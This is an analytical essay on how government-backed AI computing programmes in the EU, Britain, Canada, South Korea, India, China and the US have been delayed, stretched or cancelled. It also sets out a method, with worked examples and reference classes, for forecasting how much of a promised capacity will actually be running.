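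Some of the proposals are bigger than the tender requires. Lockwood describes a plan led by the telecoms company Telefónica for a site at Móra la Nova in Spain, with 54 MW at first and up to 179 MW later. A French consortium called AION hopes to reach 200 MW and 288,000 H100-equivalents. France is not on the list for large sites, so a purely French project would have to bid as a medium one and could receive at most €500 million from the EU, however many chips it installed.

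Few European companies have built anything on this scale. In June EuroHPC JU planned to require bidders to have built and run an AI data centre of at least 5 MW in the previous three years. A full-size gigafactory needs at least 24 times as much power.

Each consortium also has to find private customers for most of its capacity. The tender lets American cloud companies become major customers and exempts the services they sell from many of the rules that keep the sites under European control. Open Future objects that the customers with enough demand to make the gigafactories viable are likely to be the companies Europe wants to depend on less. It also argues that the EU is betting on demand for sites of this size, which European users may not need.

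The objection about dependence is stronger than the one about demand. The shortage of computing capacity in 2026 suggests a finished site would attract customers, but perhaps not at European prices. The Associated Press cited a Commission finding that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Customers who don't need a European site may therefore prefer a cheaper one abroad.

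Guaranteed purchases should still help with finance. Abdulla and colleagues found that carbon capture projects succeeded more often when they had a buyer for their carbon dioxide, and the EU is about as credible as a buyer can be. But its purchases would cover only a limited part of the revenue.

#### The machines Europe already has

The EU's state-owned machines have a better record. EuroHPC JU counts 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, with €2.6 billion of investment. These are smaller centres, mostly attached to public supercomputers. JUPITER is running, and an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo supercomputer entered the TOP500 for the first time in November 2026. A second European exascale machine (one capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second), Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

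### Britain: one project restored, another without power

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer, which was to cost about £800 million. Labour won the election in July 2024 and cancelled the project the next month, along with £500 million for other AI computing. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine, but nobody had begun to build the computer, so the government could cancel the project at little cost.

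The cancellation fits Lewis's finding that programmes are more vulnerable when the party that created them loses power. But in June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. By then it had published a plan to increase publicly owned AI computing twentyfold by 2030, which gave it its own reason to want the machine. The project would therefore have counted as cancelled at the end of 2024 but only as delayed six months later.

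A smaller public project, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, went well. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, cost about £225 million and needed only a few megawatts of power. It opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after the government announced the funding.

The site at Loughton in Essex depends on private money. In January 2025 the government publicised a plan by Nscale, a British start-up, to build the country's largest sovereign AI data centre there by 2026. That September, Nscale and Microsoft announced that the site would house Britain's largest AI supercomputer, with about 23,000 Nvidia chips. Nscale planned to start at 50 MW and later expand to 90 MW. If the site ran continuously at 90 MW, it would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes.

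In late September 2026, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the supercomputer's site might not have enough power until the next decade. Three weeks later, according to AFP's *Microsoft exits data centre deal in blow to UK AI ambitions* (2026), Microsoft confirmed that it had left the deal, apparently because of the wait for electricity.

A data centre can be ready long before its grid connection. Builders can put up the halls in a year or two, but the network company may have to build substations and reinforce supply lines, and the site often waits in a queue behind other customers. A government that promises a large site by a particular year therefore depends on a network company it may not own to connect the site on time. Isambard-AI avoided most of this problem because it was small.

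Microsoft's departure embarrassed the government but left it with little to decide, because it had no construction budget to cut and no contract to end. It could still help Nscale by speeding up the grid connection or buying computing time, but a purchase would mean subsidising a project it had only endorsed.

### Canada, South Korea and India

Canada's government promised in its November 2026 budget to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 MW of computing. The country now has roughly 300 MW of AI data-centre capacity, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026), an article on the technology news site BetaKit. The government would use tools including offtake agreements (promises to buy) and backstops (promises to pay if another buyer does not).

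Canada's pledge addresses a different problem from the EU's. Canadian data centres have plenty of potential customers, but developers prefer large foreign companies with good credit to small domestic start-ups. The government apparently intends to group the start-ups and guarantee their purchases, so that developers can borrow against the contracts. The plan was still being developed in November and had no sites or dates.

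The Canadian pledge adds to a C$2 billion strategy from 2024, which combined public supercomputers, support for commercial data centres and help with the cost of computing time. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the prime minister who helped design that strategy, told BetaKit that 500 MW would be a lot now but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Bell, a telecoms company, plans a single 1,200 MW data centre in Saskatchewan. That is more than the 930 MW minimum for all seven European gigafactories at full size, although the two figures may not include cooling in the same way.

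South Korea had trouble finding companies willing to accept its terms for a national AI computing centre worth about 2.5 trillion won ($1.8 billion). It invited bids in May and June 2025 and received none either time. The state would have owned 51 per cent and could have made its partners buy back its stake. After officials reduced the public stake to less than 30 per cent and dropped the buy-back rule, a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid that October, with a target of 50,000 advanced chips by 2030.

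India exceeded its target for AI chips, at least on paper. In March 2024 its government approved a five-year AI programme of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion), with a target of at least 10,000 chips. By late 2025 private suppliers had offered more than 38,000, which approved users could rent at subsidised rates. India did not have to build data centres first, because the suppliers already had sites or were building them anyway. But some of the chips offered may not yet be running, so the count may overstate what users could rent.

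### China's idle centres

China has had the opposite problem from Britain, because many of its finished data centres are short of customers. In 2022 the government launched a national computing network that placed large clusters in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve eastern cities. Local governments and state companies then built hundreds of AI centres during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

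In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres were often using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. It also found that more than 100 data-centre projects had been cancelled over 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Officials were planning to sell the centres' spare capacity through a common network by 2028.

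Some centres were far from their users, which slowed responses, and others used mixtures of chips that were hard to combine for one large task. These reports are more than a year old, and demand for AI has grown quickly since, so many of the centres may be busier now. Even so, the reports show that installed capacity is an incomplete measure of success, because a Chinese local government could meet its construction target on time and still get little for its money.

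### The American national laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the department to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories into a common AI platform for science. The order set deadlines but provided no new money, and Congress still had to fund the work through the department's budget. The mission had no target for total computing power, so it is difficult to tell whether it is behind.

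The department's recent machines also involve private money. In October 2025 it announced two AI systems at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox was to have 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2026. Solstice was to have 100,000, which would make it as large as one of Europe's large gigafactories even if each chip were counted only once. The companies contribute equipment and investment in return for a share of the computing power. This reduces the government's costs but also lets a company affect whether a system gets built.

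The history of Aurora, an older computer at Argonne, gives an idea of how the department reacts to delay. In 2015 the department ordered a machine that would perform 180 million billion calculations a second in 2018. Intel cancelled the planned processor, and in 2017 the department changed the order to an exascale machine, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, for 2021. Aurora reached that speed in May 2024. The department kept paying through a six-year delay and received a machine more than five times as powerful as the one it first ordered.

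### What is running late

The delays have little to do with how well AI works. The chips that gigafactories need are already on sale, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help European consortia obtain them. Opening a gigafactory doesn't require inventing a new kind of reactor or a processor that can reason with logic. Ali Asaria of the company Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price", so weak demand was not the immediate problem in North America either.

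Progress in AI makes a fixed computing target less valuable each year. If the leading AI supercomputer keeps doubling in performance every nine months, the pace that Pilz and colleagues measured, it would be about 20 times as powerful in mid-2028 as in March 2025. A gigafactory that opened on time with the number of chips planned in 2025 would then be far smaller relative to the leader than its sponsors had expected. Power shortages may slow the leaders as well, but are unlikely to stop their progress.

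A smaller site can still be useful, because hospitals, universities and start-ups can run existing models without the largest machine in the world. A site meant to train models that compete with the best American ones loses much more from a delay of two or three years. The EU wants its gigafactories to do both, and the plan to run existing models is more likely to survive.

### Which of the six outcomes?

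The table lists the outcome that best fits each programme at the latest point described above. Only some of these outcomes reflect a government decision.

| Programme | State's role | Main change since the promise | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Guarantees demand | Two more sites planned, smaller minimum sizes, later deadlines | Stretch, with a larger total on paper |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | Owns | More centres, with another exascale machine due in 2027 | Expand |
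| Edinburgh supercomputer | Owns | Cancelled in 2024, restored in 2025 | Stretch |
| Essex site | Endorses | Power delayed, Microsoft gone | Stretch, without a government decision |
| Canadian computing pledges | Subsidises and guarantees demand | 500 MW added to the 2024 strategy | Expand |
| South Korean computing centre | Part-owns | No bidders until officials eased the terms | Stretch |
| Indian AI programme | Subsidises | More than three times the target number of chips on offer | Expand |
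| Chinese local centres | Owns and subsidises | Idle capacity, with plans to sell it through a network | Some cancelled, others redefined |
| Aurora, US | Owns | Six years late, with a more powerful design | Stretch and expand |

Apart from some local projects in China, none of these programmes has ended permanently. That is only weak evidence that governments are committed to them, because most are less than three years old. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of closure for American agencies started low and rose as politicians saw more failures. No consortium has started building a gigafactory with EU money yet, so the gigafactories have not had a chance to fail publicly.

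## How can one forecast a state-backed AI compute programme that falls behind?

Governments have cancelled some late technology programmes but stretched, shrunk or redefined many others. A forecast for a state-backed AI programme should therefore estimate both the chance that it survives and how much computing capacity will be running on a given date. It also needs evidence from similar projects, because a data centre differs from a breeder reactor in ways that affect how a government reacts to delay.

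### How far does the comparison hold?

AI compute programmes differ from projects like Superphénix mainly in using technology that already works. Engineers had to build Superphénix to find out whether a full-sized breeder reactor would run reliably, whereas a government opening a data centre buys chips that many customers already use. But the government does not know when the site will get electricity, whether the neighbours will accept it, or what computing time will be worth when it opens. In Pindyck's terms, this is uncertainty about outside conditions, which early spending does little to resolve.

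Private money also dominates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier share. A government that gives up its own site can usually rent time on another. But companies can run short of money too. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders became more cautious, the companies would probably drop their least promising sites first, and these may include a site that needs a state guarantee.

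Chips lose value much faster than buildings. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and $60 by March 2026, and the A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. A curve fitted to the V100's prices puts its value at about 37 per cent of the launch price after four years and 18 per cent after five. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), an essay from Princeton's technology-policy centre CITP, also predicts that old chips will find buyers, but at prices too low to justify planning on a life of five or six years.

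Shortages can interrupt the decline. The hourly rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September 2026 because companies could not get enough newer chips, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In either market, a government that halts a site soon after buying chips can sell or move them, so part of the money is not yet a sunk cost. It loses that option within a few years if it stores the chips while waiting for a grid connection.

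Builders can also open a data centre in phases, whereas a particle accelerator needs a complete ring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and finish in September 2027. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a first phase with its own power supply could open in about 24 months if the developer orders equipment early. A government in difficulty can therefore keep the first phase and quietly drop the rest, which was harder to do in most of the older programmes.

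Delay, however, is expensive. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) counts the computing time lost to delay as a cost, at a rent of $2.40 per H100 per hour. At that rate, each month of delay at a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $175 million, assuming the chips would have been fully used. A government that has not yet bought its chips recovers some of this because it can buy better ones later, as the US Department of Energy did with Aurora.

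A late site also falls further behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a year's delay cuts a site's capacity relative to the largest site by more than two-thirds.

The political pressures are closer to those on earlier programmes. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, appealing to rivalry with China much as American officials had appealed to rivalry with Japan in 1983. Rivalry helped start Strategic Computing but did little to protect its budget later, so forecasters should give it little weight once a programme is under way. Prestige matters too, since governments describe many of these sites as sovereign or as the largest in the country.

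Local jobs probably protect data centres less than they protected the space shuttle. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but a finished site needs few staff. The cost to the public can be easier to see than the benefit. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the tax breaks as officials were closing schools for lack of money.

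### Opposition to construction

Organised opposition to AI data centres grew quickly in 2026, at least in the United States. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Industry supporters feared that other Democrats would copy the one-year pause (Long and Webb 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In early December a stricter New York law was on its way to Hochul (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

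On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in favour of the data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC and Bloomberg. Electricity bills and local control were among voters' main concerns, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026).

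State legislators have become less willing to subsidise data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 32 per cent of an earlier set of data centre bills introduced or increased incentives for builders, compared with 11 per cent of the bills for the 2026 sessions. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, but his choice of bills would not easily explain so large a drop.

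Estimates of how many data center projects opponents have stopped vary with what researchers count. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae, which counts only projects that stopped because of community opposition, found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Because Relae's count is narrower, the fall from 75 to 16 does not show that opposition weakened. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion.

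Most of these projects may never have been close to construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that opponents often stop projects that exist only on paper but rarely stop funded ones. They noted in June that local moratoria covered counties without data centres, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of data-centre capacity, so it has an interest in discrediting cruder ones. New York's pause came a month later and covers a much bigger state than Maine.

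Opposition can still delay a funded project for years. Oracle and STACK Infrastructure plan a campus in New Mexico for Stargate, the private programme that President Trump endorsed. They first intended to power it with their own gas turbines, but state regulators found that the turbines could exceed a pollution limit and received about 7,155 public comments. The companies then switched to fuel cells, which needed the same new pipeline. In March the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect power in 2029.

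Like the state government that blocked the Kalkar breeder, New Mexico's agencies could hold up the project without paying for it. But Oracle can build elsewhere, whereas West Germany had only one such reactor to finish. Opponents of a data-centre programme therefore tend to shrink or delay it, unless they win over the legislature that funds it.

Proposals to pause AI development itself could do more damage. A pause would leave a site built to train the largest models without a purpose, wherever it stood, but a site that runs existing models would still have customers.

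Nearly all this evidence is American and concerns private sites. European governments have so far had more trouble with budgets and grid connections than with opposition, so a forecaster should not apply American rates of opposition to the EU's gigafactories.

### From a promise to a forecast

The first job is to split the promise into stages, because a total in a press release usually combines sites in all of them.

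| Stage | Evidence that a site has reached it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A named site, size and date | No money, no customers, no grid connection |
| Funded | A signed contract or money that a legislature has voted | Permits, construction, power |
| Powered | A working connection or on-site generator | Late chips, faulty cooling |
| Running | Steady electrical load and users who can book time | Idle capacity |

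Epoch AI tracks American sites by similar milestones, which are harder to exaggerate than announcements. It dates the start of construction from permits or from land clearing visible in satellite images, and the start of operation from the first sign of live electrical load.

Most slippage happens early. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 90 per cent of the 583 projects companies announced in 2025 had not reached the execution stage, and that the data firm GlobalData gave only 6 per cent of those a high chance of reaching it. By contrast, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast for sites that the largest cloud companies were building themselves by only about 1 per cent in six months.

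Funded projects can still be delayed waiting for power. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) notes that grid limits could delay about 20 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Local power plants and new lines would help, but *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of capacity would still face connection delays in 2030.

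The forecast next needs separate base rates for cancellation and delay. The cancellation rate is about 3 per cent a year for the British list of major projects and about 4 per cent for Lewis's American agencies. Delay rates should come from data centres, because reactors and airliners were late for different reasons. Sightline Climate, a research firm, found that 26 per cent of 110 large data centres due to open in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

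Forecasters can then adjust for the programme's sponsor, exit cost and demand. Having a different party in power raised the yearly risk for American agencies by about two-thirds, which would increase a 3 per cent risk to 5 per cent.

Low exit costs make a programme easier to cancel. But the EU pays its gigafactory builders nothing until a site opens, so ministers looking for savings would find little to cut in the early years. Such a programme can stay officially open long after people have stopped expecting it to deliver.

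Demand matters most where the state guarantees only part of a site's revenue. If rents fall, the builder finds it harder to borrow, and the government can rent the same computing time more cheaply elsewhere.

The last step is to estimate how much capacity will be running by a chosen date, because a project can survive and still miss its target. In March 2025 the cloud company Nebius's builder in New Jersey promised 100 MW by the end of that year. Late equipment and slow installation left about 25 MW running in mid-December, and the first 50 MW was complete only in January or February, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the project would survive, but assumed it would meet its target, would have overestimated its mid-December capacity about fourfold.

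### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the cancellation rate, which is close to the British rate. A government promises 100 units of computing capacity in four years. Each year there is a 3 per cent chance that it cancels the programme, so 88.5 per cent of such programmes survive (0.97^4). By the deadline, 30 per cent of the survivors have delivered everything, 45 per cent have delivered half and 25 per cent have nothing running.

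| Outcome after four years | Chance | Units running | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives and delivers in full | 26.6% | 100 | 26.6 |
| Survives and delivers half | 39.8% | 50 | 19.9 |
| Survives with nothing running | 22.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelled | 11.5% | 0 | 0 |

The expected delivery is 46.5 of the 100 units promised, a shortfall of 53.5. If nobody ever cancelled such a programme, the average would rise only to 52.5, so cancellation explains about 6 units of the shortfall. Delay and shrinking explain the other 47.5. Most cancelled programmes would have fallen short anyway, so attributing their whole promise to cancellation, which gives 11.5 units, would overstate its effect.

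Outcomes vary widely around the average. The programme is very likely to survive, but it has about a one in three chance of having nothing running at the deadline. A buyer who needs 50 units should therefore use the 66 per cent chance of getting at least that many rather than the average.

Mistakes about delay also matter more than similar mistakes about politics. If the opposing party holds power for all four years and the yearly risk rises to 5 per cent, expected delivery falls by 3.7 units, to 42.8. If instead only 20 per cent of survivors deliver in full and 35 per cent have nothing running, it falls by 8.9 units, to 37.6. Forecasters with limited time should therefore usually spend more on grid connections than on elections.

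### Is the choice of comparison arbitrary?

British government projects may be a poor guide to data centres, and rerunning the example with a different reference class gives a different answer.

| Reference class | Yearly cancellation risk | What survivors deliver on time | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative example | 3% | 30% all, 45% half, 25% nothing | 46.5 |
| Large data centres due in 2025 | About 1% | 74% all, 26% nothing | 71 |
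| American data centres claimed for 2026 | Already included | A third of the total | 33 |
| Carbon-capture capacity planned worldwide | Already included | 12% of the total, eventually | 12 at most |

The second row uses Sightline's figures of nine cancellations and 777 tracked projects announced since January 2024, which suggest a cancellation rate of about 1 per cent a year. That rate is probably too low, since Relae's count of stopped projects has doubled since 2025. At 5 per cent a year, the expected delivery would be 60 units. The calculation also assumes that late sites had nothing running by their deadline, which is probably too harsh.

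The third row comes from *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) by SynMax, a satellite-monitoring company. SynMax found that nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, had once claimed a 2026 opening, and it now expects about 200 projects with 10 GW. This row differs from Sightline's mainly because SynMax started with all announced projects, while Sightline started with projects that had reached the year they were due.

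A site with signed contracts and builders at work belongs in the same reference class as Sightline's projects, and one that exists only in an official plan belongs with SynMax's. The carbon-capture figure suits a programme whose product may have no buyers, which is not currently true of AI computing. Forecasters should choose the class before they calculate the result, because otherwise they can pick whichever one supports the answer they already prefer.

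The example's conclusion about cancellation is most reliable for programmes that have started construction. In Sightline's class, cancellation explains only about 3 of the 29 missing units. In the carbon-capture class, it probably explains most of the missing units, because researchers counted capacity that nobody ever built.

The EU's seven gigafactories are due to have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in their first phase, perhaps by late 2028. Applying the first three rates in the table gives about 156,000, 102,000 or 73,000 in operation on time. The two lower figures look more realistic, because EuroHPC JU has not yet signed a contract and the tender has already been delayed. Even the highest is about a quarter of the 600,000 planned for the full programme.

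### Events that should change the forecast

| Event | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough qualified companies bid for the EU's large sites, where bidding was due to close on 3 December 2026 | More capacity | A bid costs money and commits a company more than an expression of interest |
| A network company signs a connection agreement with a date | More capacity, sooner | Power is often the slowest step |
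| Satellite images show building work | More capacity | Most slippage happens before construction |
| Officials extend another deadline | Later, with little change in survival | Later stages cannot start until the contracts exist |
| The EU's 2028–2034 budget leaves out the expansion money | Much less capacity after the first phase | The contracts commit the EU only to the first phase |
| A different party takes power | Higher cancellation risk | Lewis found this for American agencies, but Labour restored the Edinburgh computer that it had cancelled |
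| A state or county with a planned site pauses construction | Later or smaller | Builders can wait or move |
| A private partner leaves | Much less capacity at endorsed sites | The state has no contract to enforce and no budget to replace the money |
| Rents for chips fall for several months | Less capacity at sites with guaranteed demand | Private customers must cover most of the revenue |
| Officials cut the minimum size | Less capacity, higher survival | Smaller promises are easier to keep |
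| A rival country opens a much larger site | Slightly higher survival | Rivalry helps to start programmes more than to finish them |

Some of these events are connected. A fall in rents may cause a partner to leave, and a forecaster who marks the programme down fully for both would count the same problem twice.

Gina Hinojosa's election as governor of Texas is a recent example of a change of sponsor. During the campaign she called on her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock. Her victory should raise the estimated delay more for new sites in Texas than for Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, because a moratorium usually stops new permits and leaves existing buildings alone.

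### Forecasts of a national AI project

The best-known published forecasts concern a far larger, hypothetical American programme. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US government project could train a single model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027 if it took over private resources and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. That is about 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

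Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from Apollo's peak, when NASA received about 0.8 per cent of GDP, which would now be $244 billion a year. It assumes three years of such spending, with 80 per cent going on hardware whose performance for the same price improves by 30 per cent a year. If the chips then ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their capacity, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second projects Nvidia's sales in the United States and assumes that the project takes most of the chips, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

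The project would need 7.4 GW of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible because developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to put its orders first. But the developers of the New Mexico campus could not get a gas pipeline approved even though they had the money. A national project might override such objections, but that would take political support, which Berg and Ho assume.

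They say they are not predicting that the project will happen. They also note that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that buying on this scale would raise prices, and that engineers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. Their forecast is best read as an upper limit on what money could buy. The 2027 date now looks out of reach for a government project, because the three years of spending would have had to begin in 2025. The Genesis Mission, which Washington launched that November, came with no new money and left private chips with their owners.

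Being delayed would hurt such a project more than being scaled down. The computing used in training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so a project that delivered half its planned computing would be only six months behind by that measure. One that delivered all of it two years late would have lost its whole lead.

*IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts the politics that Berg and Ho assume. Aschenbrenner expects alarm in Washington "somewhere around 26/27", followed by serious discussion of a government project. His argument depends on officials seeing AI as a decisive military technology and on China mounting a formidable effort of its own. The evidence on China is mixed, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest,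 Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Supporters of a project could argue that this lead is worth defending, while opponents could cite it as a reason not to hurry.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on LessWrong, compares AI with industries such as electricity, aerospace and the internet. A reader objected that AI depends on enormous training clusters, which a government could control much as it can control uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons, and that none of the other industries had a single difficult step like this. The objection is reasonable, but a government that can monitor or restrict those clusters has less need to own them.

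Demand for a smaller state programme depends partly on whether private computing keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that it will until 2030. It lists the most credible reasons the trend might break as a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI. If investors lost confidence, the EU's gigafactories would struggle to find private customers, but EuroHPC JU, which owns JUPITER, could buy the chips for its next supercomputer more cheaply.
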